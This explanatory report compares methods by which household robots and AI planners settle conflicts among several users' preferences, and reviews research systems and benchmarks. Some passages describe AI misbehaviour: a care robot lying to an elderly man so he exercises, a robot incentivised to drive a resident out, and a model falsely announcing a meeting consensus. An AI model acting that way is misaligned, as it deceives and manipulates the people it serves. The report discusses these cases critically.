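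The robot's actions may also affect who stays. With three residents, vacuuming gives an average score of 0.67. If the noise drives Ben out, the average for Ana and Chloe is 0.85, so a robot that maximised the average satisfaction of its current users would have an incentive to make him leave. Maximising the total removes that incentive, because the total falls from 2.00 to 1.70 when he leaves, but it rewards the robot for attracting more lodgers even if everyone already there becomes worse off. A designer can avoid both incentives by scoring each plan on how it affects everyone living there when it begins, including anyone who leaves because of it.

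## Should one number decide at all?

The sum, maximin and the Nash product can favour different actions, but each gives every action a single group value, and the robot picks the action with the highest value. Critics object to letting that value decide, whichever formula produces it.

### The case against a single score

Suppose Ben asks why the robot vacuumed during his call, and it replies that 2.00 is more than 1.92. The reply is true, but Ben doesn't know whether the robot took his call into account, whose wishes outweighed his, or what he could say to change the result. Civit argues that merging several human values into one number removes the reasoning behind people's preferences, and that users who don't understand a decision can't give the feedback that would correct it. If Ben's client is about to cancel a contract, he could tell Chloe, and she might change her mind. Telling the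 robot makes no difference until somebody converts the news into a higher weight.

A total with two decimal places also suggests more precision than the residents can supply. If each of them gave quiet 0.03 more weight and safety 0.03 less, mopping would have the highest total, and few people could say which set of weights better matched their preferences. In the flat-rental experiment by Sun and colleagues, reversing the direction of the trade-off questions changed the average weights by up to 0.06.

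The moral objection is that enough small conveniences can outweigh a serious danger to one person. If five more residents move in who care only about quiet, waiting totals 6.00, mopping 5.92 and vacuuming 2.00. Each newcomer would like slightly more peace than mopping allows, so the robot leaves the puddle where Ana may slip on it. Many people would say Ana has a right to a reasonably safe hallway, however many neighbours would enjoy the silence.

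Another objection is mathematical. In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) reply to a claim that maximising a single reward could produce all the abilities of intelligence. They point out that a weighted sum can never select some reasonable compromises. For example, suppose Ana and Chloe both want help, and the robot could divide its time and give each a score of 0.45. No person weights would make the robot choose this. If the weights sum to 1, dividing its time scores 0.45 overall, while fully helping the person with the larger weight scores at least 0.5. A defender of the sum could answer that both users would rather toss a coin for the robot's full help, which gives each an expected score of 0.5.

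Vamplew and colleagues add that no single number can represent a strict order of priorities. This is true when outcomes vary continuously, but a robot with a finite list of actions can always number them in order of preference. Their most practical point is that a system with separate scores can adapt at once when priorities change, unlike one that has learned only from a merged score. The household robot already has this benefit if it keeps a separate profile for each resident.

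### Limits and ranked priorities

A household can protect Ana by having the robot discard dangerous actions before it compares the rest. Suppose the minimum safety score is 0.5, which corresponds to a 3.5% chance that someone slips. The robot discards any action that scores lower, then adds up the users' scores for each remaining action. Waiting has a safety score of 0, so the robot discards it. With three residents this doesn't change the robot's choice, because waiting would not have had the highest total anyway. With the five extra residents, the robot now mops the puddle instead of waiting.

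The household should state the limit as a risk, because the risk that a score of 0.5 represents can change when the options change. With the non-slip mat from the earlier example, waiting carries a 3.5% risk and just meets the limit, but on a local scale waiting would still score 0 and fail. The robot also needs a fallback for when no action passes. If the vacuum and the mop are both broken, it could stand beside the puddle and call someone.

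The robot must still count safety when it compares the actions that pass the check. If a designer assumed that all of these actions were safe enough and had the robot compare them only on other grounds, mopping would beat vacuuming by 1.20 to 0.80 for the original three residents, although mopping carries three times the risk.

Instead of setting a limit, a designer can rank the objectives. Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022) describe algorithms that learn to follow a strict order of priorities in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*. The learner maximises the first reward, then maximises the second among the policies that do equally well on the first, and so on. If safety comes first in the hallway, quiet counts only when two actions are equally safe. The robot would therefore always vacuum, even at three in the morning to lower the risk from 1.01% to 1%.

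A tolerance makes the order less strict. The robot keeps every action whose safety score is within the tolerance of the best one, then picks the quietest of these. With a tolerance of 0.6, vacuuming and mopping both qualify, so the robot mops. But its choice can now depend on an action it would not have used. If the vacuum breaks, the best available safety score becomes the mop's 0.6, so waiting also qualifies, and the robot waits instead of mopping because waiting is quieter.

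Skalse and colleagues point out that a ranking doesn't require anyone to know in advance how much safety is achievable. If even the safest action in a house leaves a 5% risk, a limit of 3.5% would rule out every action, while a ranking would still pick the safest one.

The algorithms provably reach the right policy under certain conditions. For those that learn a value for each action, the tolerance must be smaller than the smallest difference in value between any two actions, which a designer usually can't know beforehand. With a larger tolerance τ, the long-run loss on each of the top two priorities is at most τ/(1 − γ), where γ is a number below 1 that sets how much later rewards count. If τ is 0.01 and γ is 0.99, the loss could be as large as 1, so small concessions on safety can add up. The algorithms also don't guarantee safety during learning, so a household robot should learn in simulation.

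A designer can combine both ideas by putting safety first only until it reaches a threshold. Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, report that earlier methods for such problems lacked theoretical guarantees and sometimes never reached the goal. They propose fixes that improve performance in many cases.

### Letting people choose from the good options

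Instead of choosing, the robot could show its users the Pareto-optimal actions, those that no other action beats in one respect without being worse in another. In the hallway, the list depends on whether the robot compares the actions' attributes or the users' scores. If it compares attributes, all three actions are on the list, including waiting, because it is the quietest. If it compares scores, waiting is left out because all three residents prefer mopping to waiting.

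Shaikh and Goodrich (2017), in *Design and Evaluation of Adverb Palette*, built displays of this kind for a person directing a robot through a town. An algorithm finds the Pareto-optimal paths, and the user sets how much it matters that the robot travels "quickly", "stealthily" and "safely". The user does this by mixing three colours on one display, moving three sliders that always add up to 100 on another, or picking a point in a coloured triangle on a third. The display then highlights the path that best matches the mix.

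They tested these displays on 24 people, along with a fourth on which users drew their own path. Participants followed written commands, such as a request for a quick and safe path. With the palette, sliders and triangle, they chose mixes that matched the intended ones with at least 90% accuracy. Drawing a path was slower and less accurate. The palette and sliders took less effort than the triangle. But the participants were given their priorities, so the study doesn't show whether people can use the displays to express their own.

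Such a display still relies on a single number to match the mix to a path. Shaikh and Goodrich use cosine similarity:

similarity = (h · p) / (|h| |p|)

Here h is the user's mix, p is the list of an option's scores, and the result is highest when h and p are in the same proportions. Suppose the residents set the sliders to their average attribute weights of 40% for safety, 33% for quiet and 27% for cleanliness. Vacuuming scores higher than mopping on a weighted sum, by 0.67 to 0.64, but mopping scores higher on cosine similarity, by 0.98 to 0.81, because its attribute scores are more evenly balanced. The residents would see a highlighted action and might never learn that a different formula would have changed which one was highlighted.

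The display also doesn't determine who gets to choose. The choice will depend on who is holding the tablet, because Ana would pick the vacuum and Ben would pick the mop.

### Checking several ethical principles

Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel, in *The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots*, worry that a robot that merely optimises might cause considerable harm because the final result scores well. Their software library, HERA, therefore checks each action against several ethical principles. A designer first describes the possible actions, what each one causes, what the robot intends, and how good or bad each consequence is. The library then applies tests such as these:

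- Utilitarian principle: no alternative has a higher total utility.
- Pareto principle: no alternative is better in some respect without being worse in another. In HERA, this applies to consequences, not to users' preferences.
- Principle of double effect: the act itself is not bad, the robot intends something good and nothing bad, the harm is not a means to the good, and the good outweighs the harm.

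In one of their examples, a care robot tries to get the elderly Mr Smith to exercise by falsely telling him that it will end up in the junkyard if he doesn't. The false belief has a utility of −1, good health 5 and poor health −5. Lying therefore totals 4 and honesty −5, so the utilitarian principle permits only the lie. The Pareto principle permits both, since lying leads to better health and honesty avoids the false belief. The principle of double effect forbids the lie, because the false belief is what gets him to exercise.

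When the principles disagree, the robot can ask a person before acting. Lindner and colleagues cite a psychological study in which the utilitarian and Pareto principles disagreed in exactly the cases that people found morally difficult, so disagreement may be a useful sign of a difficult case. The results also depend on technical definitions, such as what counts as a cause. HERA's version of double effect permits a crew to throw the heaviest passenger off a sinking boat because he would drown anyway, so by HERA's test the throw doesn't cause his death.

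HERA can also handle uncertainty about what people value. In one example, a robot starts with no information about whether baking a cake or killing three people is good. After it sees someone praise a cake, the probability it assigns to baking being permissible rises from 0.50 to 0.80 under the principle of double effect. Under the utilitarian principle, the probability stays at 0.50 because killing might be even better, and it rises to 0.80 only after the robot sees someone condemn a death.

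These tests don't help much with the spill. The vacuum's noise is a side effect, not the means of drying the floor, so double effect permits vacuuming if the good outweighs the harm. HERA checks this by adding up utilities. Its models also don't represent separate people, as Lindner and colleagues acknowledge, so they can't show that Ben bears most of the noise while Ana gets most of the safety. HERA is better suited to stopping a robot from lying to Mr Smith than to dividing benefits among housemates.

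### Helping users to agree

A robot can also try to resolve the disagreement by looking for a new action. Ben could take his call upstairs, where the vacuum would disturb him no more than the mop does now. Vacuuming would then be worth 0.86 to him, and all three residents would prefer this plan to any of the original actions, unless the bother of moving lowers its value to Ben by more than 0.13. A formula can select this plan only if it is on the list of actions.

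In their workshop paper on robot mediators, Civit and colleagues distinguish four levels of explanation. The robot can act without explaining, explain its decision, tell a user that somebody else wants something different, or pass on that person's reasons. In their soda example, the robot could tell the drinker about the nutritionist's advice and offer water. If the drinker accepts but looks unhappy, the robot can report this to the nutritionist, who might agree to a few sodas a week.

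Passing on reasons makes a compromise easier to find, but it may reveal that Ana has been falling. Mediation also takes time, and the most stubborn resident may get their way repeatedly. Civit and colleagues have not tested their proposal with users, and they leave open how it would affect trust in the robot and relations between the people involved.

### Weighing arguments

Gradual argumentation keeps people's reasons in the calculation. In their 2025 paper on robots with several users, Civit and colleagues apply it to frailty tests for older adults. The robot guides a patient through balance and walking tests and asks about their health. If a test goes wrong, the robot must decide whether to repeat it, and the caregiver and patient may disagree about this.

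The framework contains three kinds of arguments: users' reasons, such as "I'm short on time"; the robot's observations, such as a sign that the patient may fall; and the options themselves, "repeat" and "don't repeat". As in the feeding-robot example, each argument has a base score and can support or attack others. Both options start at 0.5.

To find an argument's final strength, the robot subtracts the total strength of its attackers from the total strength of its supporters. Call the result E and the base score b. The formula, known as the quadratic energy model, is

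- strength = b + (1 − b) × E²/(1 + E²) if E is positive
- strength = b − b × E²/(1 + E²) if E is zero or negative

Support therefore moves the strength towards 1, and attacks move it towards 0.

Suppose the caregiver wants to repeat failed tests because the robot sometimes measures badly and because patients deserve a second chance. The patient is short on time and so doesn't want to repeat them. Each of these three reasons supports one option and attacks the other, and all base scores are 0.5. For "repeat", E = 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.5, so E²/(1 + E²) = 0.2 and the strength is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6. For "don't repeat", E is −0.5 and the strength is 0.4, so the robot will repeat the tests.

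Then the patient loses balance. This observation supports the fall-risk argument, raising its strength from 0.5 to 0.6. That argument attacks "repeat", so E for that option becomes 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1. The strengths are now 0.495 for repeating the tests and 0.505 for not repeating them, so the robot changes its decision without retraining. But if the fall-risk argument had started below 0.375 instead of at 0.5, the robot would have kept repeating the tests.

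How the designer connects the arguments can also change the result. Suppose there is no sign of a fall, but the patient adds that they have another appointment soon and that a relative is waiting. In the framework, both statements support "I'm short on time" and raise its strength from 0.5 to 0.75. The caregiver's two reasons total 1, so the robot repeats the test. If the designer had connected all three of the patient's reasons directly to the options, they would have totalled 1.5 and the patient would have won. This resembles the double counting that a badly drawn value tree can cause.

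Civit and colleagues developed the arguments with healthcare professionals and patients, then calculated the decision for every combination of them, with all base scores at 0.5:

| Who wants to repeat | Arguments | Repeat | Don't repeat | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | All | 1.6% | 92.2% | 6.2% |
| Patient | No fall-risk arguments | 25.0% | 25.0% | 50.0% |
| Caregiver | All | 13.4% | 83.2% | 3.4% |
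| Caregiver | No fall-risk arguments | 39.2% | 49.5% | 11.3% |

The fall-risk arguments make the robot much more cautious. In a sensitivity analysis, the robot chose to repeat less and less often as the base score for fall risk rose from 0 to 1. When all the arguments in the caregiver's case were active, direct connections to an option changed its strength by 0.11 to 0.15, and indirect ones by about 0.01 or less. A patient who wants to influence the robot therefore needs a reason that bears directly on the choice.

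Every combination counts equally in the percentages, though some will be common in a clinic and others rare. The percentages describe how the framework behaves but can't show whether patients or caregivers would accept its decisions. Civit was still planning user studies in May 2026.

The robot compares the strength of arguments only when the users' preferences conflict. If the caregiver and the patient both want to repeat a test, the robot repeats it, however strong the fall-risk argument is. A clinic would need a separate safety limit for such cases.

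Argumentation can also work without numerical strengths. *The Jiminy Advisor* (2018) proposes a moral adviser for machines, and *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) illustrates it with a smart home whose stakeholders are a family, a manufacturer and the legal system. The adviser first checks whether the stakeholders' arguments settle the question. If not, it combines their rules and tries again. If that fails too, it applies a rule about whose view takes precedence in that situation. Somebody has to write that last rule, which serves the same purpose as person weights.

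### The decision analyst's replies

A decision analyst can answer that these alternatives still contain numbers and value judgements, often in less visible places. Somebody must set the base scores in an argumentation framework, and in the feeding-robot example by Civit and colleagues, different scores reverse the decision. The frailty example is closer to a weighted sum than it looks, because each direct argument supports one option and attacks the other by the same amount, so the option with the larger total of argument strengths always wins. The quadratic formula affects the decision only through how much indirect arguments strengthen or weaken the direct ones.

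Setting a limit also implies trade-offs. Keeney (2002), in *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs*, defines a value trade-off as the gain on one objective needed to make up for a loss on another. A household that sets its limit at 3.5% instead of 2% has decided to allow mopping, with its 3% risk, partly because the vacuum is loud. It has also decided that no amount of quiet could justify a 3.6% risk. Both decisions may be sensible, but the household should make them knowingly. In a paper on environmental policy, Gregory argues that attempts to involve communities often fail partly because organisers are reluctant to face hard trade-offs.

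Using ranges instead of exact weights can meet the complaint about false precision. López-García, in *A Proposal for Selecting the Most Value-Aligned Preferences in Decision-Making*, calculates each option's lowest and highest score over all permitted weights, then takes a point between them:

score = (1 − λ) × lowest + λ × highest

His method measures scores by distance from an ideal option, but the idea also works with a weighted sum. If the permitted weights include Ana's, Ben's, Chloe's and everything in between, vacuuming scores between 0.30 and 0.90 and mopping between 0.57 and 0.73. Vacuuming wins if λ is above about 0.61, and mopping wins if it is below. The residents no longer need exact weights, but somebody still has to choose λ.

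The best reply to the objection that a weighted sum hides a robot's reasons is that the robot can explain the sum. *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning* (Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan, 2020) describes a delivery robot that weighs travel time, collisions and intrusiveness. The robot explains its route by describing an alternative, stating what that alternative would improve and worsen, and saying that the improvement isn't worth the loss.

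They tested this on 99 people, assigning each a set of priorities. Participants judged whether the robot's route best fit those priorities. Everyone saw the route's time, collisions and intrusiveness, but only half saw the comparison with alternatives. The odds of a correct judgement were about 3.8 times higher in that half. The effect matters most when the robot has the wrong priorities, because people then find its mistakes harder to spot. The fitted model implies that a typical participant would judge such a case correctly about 44% of the time without the comparison and 75% with it. So attribute scores can explain a choice, but people also need to see what the robot rejected. Chen, Boggess and Feng (2020), in *Towards Transparent Robotic Planning via Contrastive Explanations*, also found that such comparisons improved understanding and trust among 100 participants.

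Neither experiment involved a conflict between users. The robot would need to tell Ben that mopping would have spared him most of the noise but raised the risk of a slip from 1% to 3% and left the floor less clean. It should add that it compared his gain of 0.43 with a combined loss of 0.51 for Ana and Chloe. He can then dispute the 3%, the scores or the equal weight given to each user. The robot could also tell him that it would have mopped if his weight for quiet had been 0.77 instead of 0.70, but he would then know exactly how much to exaggerate that weight to change the robot's choice.

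### How the approaches compare

| Approach | What users can inspect | Effort for users | Consistency | Pareto principle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of users' scores | Scores and weights | High at first, then low | Stable on a fixed scale | Holds |
| Limit, then sum | Limit, scores and weights | Slightly higher | Abrupt change at the limit | Can fail |
| Ranked priorities | Order and tolerance | Low | Can depend on unused actions | Can fail |
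| Pareto display | Options and their effects | A choice every time | Depends on who chooses | Holds if the display compares users' scores |
| HERA | Causes and broken principles | Low, but high for designers | Principles can conflict | Can fail |
| Mediation | One another's reasons | High every time | Depends on the negotiation | Likely to hold if users know all the options |
| Gradual argumentation | Arguments and their strengths | Moderate | Depends on how the designer connects reasons | Can fail when users disagree |

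In this table, the Pareto principle concerns users' preferences among actions. Gradual argumentation can violate it because a single conflict lets the robot choose any option. If Ana and Ben disagree about the vacuum, the robot picks the option with the strongest arguments, which could be waiting, even though all three residents prefer mopping. Ranked priorities can also violate it. If everyone in the house had Ben's weights, they would all prefer mopping, but a robot that put safety strictly first would vacuum.

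For the household, a limit followed by a sum protects Ana without requiring a discussion at every spill. The robot can explain its choices by comparing the options, and the residents can save mediation for decisions that will come up often. But suppose Ana is in bed with a migraine and all three residents would rather the robot waited, but the limit forbids it from waiting. Ana should be able to waive the limit for the afternoon if its only purpose is to protect her, but if it also protects Chloe's guests, the residents can't waive it on their behalf.

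## What has been built, and how do robot planners choose today?

Early designs for considerate home robots calculated utilities from hand-written models of health or from general laws. Many newer designs use a language model to choose the robot's actions.

### Early designs

Cloos (2005), in *The Utilibot Project*, proposed a home robot that would pick whatever action does most for human well-being. The first version would mop floors, make tea, wipe kitchen counters and watch for medical emergencies. Its software has four parts:

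- A Bayesian network, which links causes to effects by probabilities, estimates the user's health from a wearable monitor and a medical questionnaire. It includes links such as the chance of a stroke given high blood pressure.
- A second network estimates household dangers, such as the chance of a fall on a wet floor.
- A decision network adds the robot's possible actions and the utility of their results.
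- A planner works out the best action for every state the robot might reach. It treats the problem as a Markov decision process, in which each action leads to new states with known probabilities.

The Utilibot would mop when the user was least likely to walk through, and could ask whether the user would need the kitchen in the next twenty minutes. That would suit Ana. But in the first version, utility depends on vital signs, on a scale from −1000 for death to +1000 for ideal readings, so Ben's call would hardly affect it.

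The scale also shows why utilities need to be tested with gambles. Cloos suggests −800 for a fever of 104°F. A gamble with an 89% chance of death and an 11% chance of ideal health has an expected utility of −780, so a robot that took the numbers literally would prefer the gamble to the fever.

The first Utilibot would serve one user. The second would also consider pleasure and pain, and only the third would consider another person, using tools from game theory that Cloos does not specify. The paper is a design sketch, and *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer et al., 2020), a survey of such systems, lists no evaluation of it.

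They also list none for the home robot in Van Dang, Tran and colleagues (2017), *Application of soar cognitive agent based on utilitarian ethics theory*. This robot runs on Soar, a software framework for reasoning and decision-making, and has information about the members of a family. When someone makes a request, it gives each possible response a utility for each of Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, which tell a robot to protect people, obey them and preserve itself. It picks the response with the highest overall utility, which may be to obey, refuse or propose an alternative. For example, if Ben told it to leave the puddle until his call ended, it might offer to mop it up instead.

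The attributes here are the laws, not anything the family said it cared about. Asimov's laws also give no way to choose between Ben's order and Chloe's if neither would hurt anyone. A follow-up paper, *Application of modified Asimov's laws to the agent of home service robot* (Van Dang, Jun and colleagues, 2018), focuses on delivering food to elderly or ill people.

These designs were typical of their field. Tolmeijer et al. found that more than half of the papers they reviewed included only an informal evaluation or none, and that almost all the systems were designed on the assumption that users could not influence the output.

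### A competition for ethical home robots

In 2021, a robotics conference held a competition to design a robot that fetches things in a simulated home. According to Robohub's *RO-MAN Roboethics Competition* (2021), the household was a single mother who is a police officer, her teenage daughter, the daughter's college-aged boyfriend, a baby and a dog. The house contained alcohol, the mother's work documents and her handgun. Seven teams attempted the challenge, but only one submitted a full solution.

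That entry, JEEVES, came from four graduate students at the University of Toronto. It is based on three principles: prevent harm, respect privacy, and act as an extension of the mother, doing only what she would accept. Five rules follow from them. For example, only an item's owner can have it delivered, nobody gets alcohol while the mother is out, and the robot refuses a delivery that would create a hazard. If the daughter asks it to bring the baby some chocolate while the dog is in the room, it refuses, because chocolate could harm the dog.

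In decision-analysis terms, JEEVES applies limits and then largely defers to one user, the mother. This avoids interpersonal comparison, because no one has to weigh the daughter's wishes against the mother's, but it also makes the mother something close to Arrow's dictator. Robohub's *Should a home robot follow what the mom says?* (2021) reports a poll of 172 people, mostly in the United States. About 43% thought the solution was effective, but about 60% disliked its assumption that the mother's intentions and choices are always good. One respondent asked what would happen if two parents disagreed, and one of the eleven judges asked what would happen if the mother were drunk.

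The poll respondents also had different priorities from the design team. JEEVES puts preventing harm first, but more respondents seemed to value privacy than physical safety. Robohub suggests that people may not believe a home robot can really hurt anyone, or may have been thinking of data breaches. The reported result gives no ranges for the attributes, so a designer can't turn it into weights.

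Another judge asked whether the robot should bring the daughter the gun if an armed thief broke in. JEEVES classes the gun as hazardous and reserves it for the mother, so it would refuse. The right answer is debatable, but the case shows a weakness of fixed categories, because the danger of handing over an object depends on what will happen if the robot doesn't.

### What robot planners prefer by default

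Instead of writing rules, a designer can show the scene to a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, and ask it what the robot should do. Han and colleagues built RobotValues, the collection that includes the example of the crying woman in the hallway, to find out which values such models' choices favour.

The dataset began as 16,000 candidate scenarios. For each, a language model received a profile from the World Values Survey, a room and a time of day, and wrote a scene in which the robot had to choose. Models then proposed 17 actions per scene, each meant to favour a different value. For each person affected, a model wrote a first-person reaction to every action and labelled it as supportive, opposed, mixed or neutral. In a separate prompt, a model used these reactions to identify the value that each action put first, such as "emotional support for the woman in acute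 distress". An image generator drew each scene from the robot's viewpoint. After automatic filtering and about 30 hours of checking images by hand, 8,707 scenes and 59,612 actions remained, or nearly seven per scene.

Han and colleagues tested ten models that robotics researchers use. They first asked each model to choose the most appropriate action in each scene, five times with the options in a different order. To rank the values, they treated each choice as a set of wins for the chosen action's value over the values of the rejected actions, and fitted the Bradley–Terry model to the results. Safety and accommodation, which means fitting in with people's routines, scored high for most models. Privacy scored low. Respondents to the competition poll tended to have the opposite priorities, so a household of people like them would have to correct the planner.

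The second test suggests that telling the planner which value to put first may not be enough. Each prompt named one value, and an answer was correct if the chosen action favoured it. Accuracy ranged from 65% to 80% when that value was also behind the model's default choice, but only from 13.4% to 24.6% when the two conflicted, so in those cases the models chose wrongly about 80% of the time on average.

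Picking at random would have been right about 20% of the time, but the models weren't necessarily choosing at random. A model that repeated its default regardless of the instruction would have scored close to zero in these cases, so the instruction probably had some effect, but not enough to be useful.

Misreading the actions explains only part of the failure. Even when models could correctly name the value behind an action, their accuracy in conflicting cases was only 15.9% to 29.3%. After Han and colleagues trained one of the smaller models on 70% of the scenes, its accuracy in conflicting cases rose from 18% to 78% on unseen scenes from the same generator. But on a separate set of questions about values, outside robotics, accuracy rose only from 48% to 53.5%.

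Both the scenes and the reactions are synthetic. Two of the researchers checked samples of the automatic filtering and largely agreed with it, but nobody asked real residents how they would feel. Only one person is visible in 60.9% of the images and two or more in 37.1%, though people outside the picture can also have a stake. At least eight of the ten models are small, with 2 to 8 billion parameters, so the 80% failure rate may not apply to the largest models.

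For a robot with several users, a bigger limitation is that the test's instructions specify which value to prioritize but not whose. "Put privacy first" could mean Ana's privacy or Ben's, so a model could pass every question without comparing Ben's loss with Ana's gain. The instruction is also much simpler than a set of weights, so a planner that can't follow it is unlikely to do well with Ana's three weights.

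Eliciting users' weights carefully adds little if the planner doesn't reliably follow them. In the earlier example, learning Ben's exact weight for quiet was worth 0.015 per spill, because the robot could then mop instead of waiting when he preferred that. If the planner switched to mopping in only one in five of the cases where it should, learning the weight would be worth 0.003 per spill.

### Assistants with several users

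Larger language models do better when someone spells out the priorities as rules. In *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 26 models, including some of that year's strongest, as shared assistants in an office. They state the problem as a weighted sum of utilities, like Harsanyi's, with added rules for whose instructions take precedence and who may see which information. They cite Keeney and Kirkwood's 1975 work on group decisions as a model for combining the utilities. But they fix the weights and utilities before testing and leave varied weights to future work.

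In the first test, people of different rank gave instructions that could conflict, and the model had to decide which to accept and then carry them out. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 97.3 out of 100 for accepting the right ones. When instructions conflicted, accuracy in carrying them out fell from 94.2% to 86.8% for GPT-5.6-Sol and from 86% to 62% for Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model.

The second test gave the model confidential information that only some users were allowed to see. GPT-5.6-Sol scored 99.9 for protecting it but only 60.4 for helping people who were entitled to it. Claude Sonnet 5 was more helpful, at 84.1, but its privacy score fell from 99.7 in the first round of conversation to 91.1 in the tenth. Even a gradual decline in privacy matters for a household robot, because it talks to the same people for years.

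The third test, scheduling a meeting, is closest to the hallway because everyone counted equally and the model had to find out what each person could accept. The best model succeeded in 80.1% of cases. One weaker model announced a consensus even though a participant had said the time was impossible.

All the users were simulated, and an office hierarchy is a poor guide to a home. Yang and colleagues warn that the fixed ranking of users is part of the test, not a recommendation. The chat interfaces they tested have a single slot for "the user", so they had to put everyone's messages in it, labelled by name. A robot built on such an interface needs separate software to keep Ana's requests and Ben's apart.

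Some recent home systems account for having several users. *Homebot* (2026) describes a voice assistant that can run on a household's own hardware, and notes that a shared interface may have to interpret requests differently for different family members. This helps the assistant understand what each person means, but it doesn't settle whose request to follow if Ana wants the vacuum on and Ben wants it off.

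*S5-SHB Agent* (2026) has a procedure for resolving conflicting commands to the same device. A command from the software agent responsible for safety always takes priority. Otherwise a language model decides, and if that fails, the system uses scores from past performance. This resembles applying a safety limit and then weighing the options, except that a language model does the weighing. The system also gives priorities to software agents with different jobs, not to residents, so it doesn't assign person weights to Ana and Ben.

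Some systems can't weigh even one person's wishes against each other. *Leveraging LLMs for Efficient and Personalized Smart Home Automation* (2026) gives the example of a user who wants a room to be both cool and quiet. The prototype turns on the air conditioner because its model of the home doesn't include noise as a side effect. Asking this user for better weights wouldn't help until the designer added noise to the predicted outcomes.

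### Prompt the model, or calculate outside it?

A designer could give the residents' weights to a language model and ask it to choose, or have the model describe the situation and use ordinary software to calculate the choice. *HygieneRoboBench* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared similar approaches on 624 simulated chores in which a robot's grippers can spread contamination. For example, a robot that has touched a dirty tray may need to wash or replace its gripper pads before it handles fruit. Washing uses water, and replacement uses spare parts.

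Each user has a ranked list of ten quantities to minimize, including water, spare parts and time. The best plan is the safe one that ranks first under this strict order of priorities. Five language models wrote complete plans. In a combined planner, GPT-5.6-Sol only translated the request into goals and objects. Other software worked out from past contacts what was contaminated, and a solver, a program that searches for the best plan within fixed constraints, chose the plan. Another planner used the solver with a simple rule-based reader instead of the language model.

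| Planner | Handled safely | Safe and best for the user | Invalid plans | Followed a change in priorities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol alone | 78.5% | 76.9% | 108 | 20 of 25 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash alone | 89.7% | 86.1% | 44 | 23 of 25 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash alone | 90.7% | 75.0% | 48 | 16 of 25 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol with solver | 94.4% | 90.4% | 0 | 24 of 25 |
| Rule-based reader with solver | 30.9% | 30.0% | 4 | 6 of 25 |

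In the first two columns, planners also get credit for recognising an impossible task. The last column covers pairs of tasks that differed only in the user's priorities, where that difference changed the ranking of the possible plans. A planner had to find the best safe plan for both tasks.

The fairest comparison is between the two planners that use GPT-5.6-Sol, and there the solver clearly helped. It also changed the kind of mistake. When the combined planner failed to handle a task safely, it either returned no plan or wrongly declared the task impossible. At home, a robot that serves food with a contaminated spoon is worse than one that annoys the user by stopping to ask for help. Of DeepSeek's safe plans, 98 were still not the best for the user's priorities. In one, the robot waited until the cocoa was cooked and poured before setting out the marshmallows, so it took 19 units of time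 instead of 13.

Still, a stronger model can come close on its own. Gemini 3.6 Flash was only 4 to 5 percentage points behind overall, and slightly ahead on tasks with a new, unexpected contact. The rule-based reader did badly, mostly because it produced no plan, so the combined planner evidently needs the language model. Chen and colleagues designed both the test and the combined planner, and gave every planner explicit rules for how contamination spreads. The result supports doing the calculation outside the model, but each task had only one user's priorities, so it doesn't show how well this works for a group.

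In the hallway example, the language model would suggest actions and forecast the chance of a slip, the noise at Ben's desk and the state of the floor. A short program would then apply any safety limit, score the forecasts with each resident's weights, and add up the results. The program applies the weights exactly, and no prompt can guarantee that a language model would do the same.

The model could still influence the choice through its forecasts. Lowering the forecast chance of a slip after mopping from 3% to 2.5% is enough to make the robot mop, so a model slightly biased toward quiet actions could change the result even without access to the weights. But people can check a forecast against a sound meter or a test patch of wet floor, whereas they can't measure whether an action was "most appropriate". The designer should also keep the residents' profiles out of the model's input, so that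 it can't adjust its forecasts to suit a particular resident or reveal Ana's weights in conversation.

The drawback of calculating outside the model is that the program ignores anything that isn't on its list. If the robot found Ana crying beside the puddle, a vision-language model might detect this, but a program that scores only safety, quiet and cleanliness would send the vacuum past her. The model should therefore be free to propose new actions or attributes to the residents, but only the residents should be able to change the weights.

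A designer who prefers to prompt the model can at least test whether it follows the weights, by changing one weight and nothing else. In the hallway, raising Ben's person weight from 1 to 1.3 should change the choice from vacuuming to mopping, but raising it to 1.1 should not. The test needs both cases because a model that chooses mopping whenever the prompt mentions Ben's weight would pass the first and fail the second.
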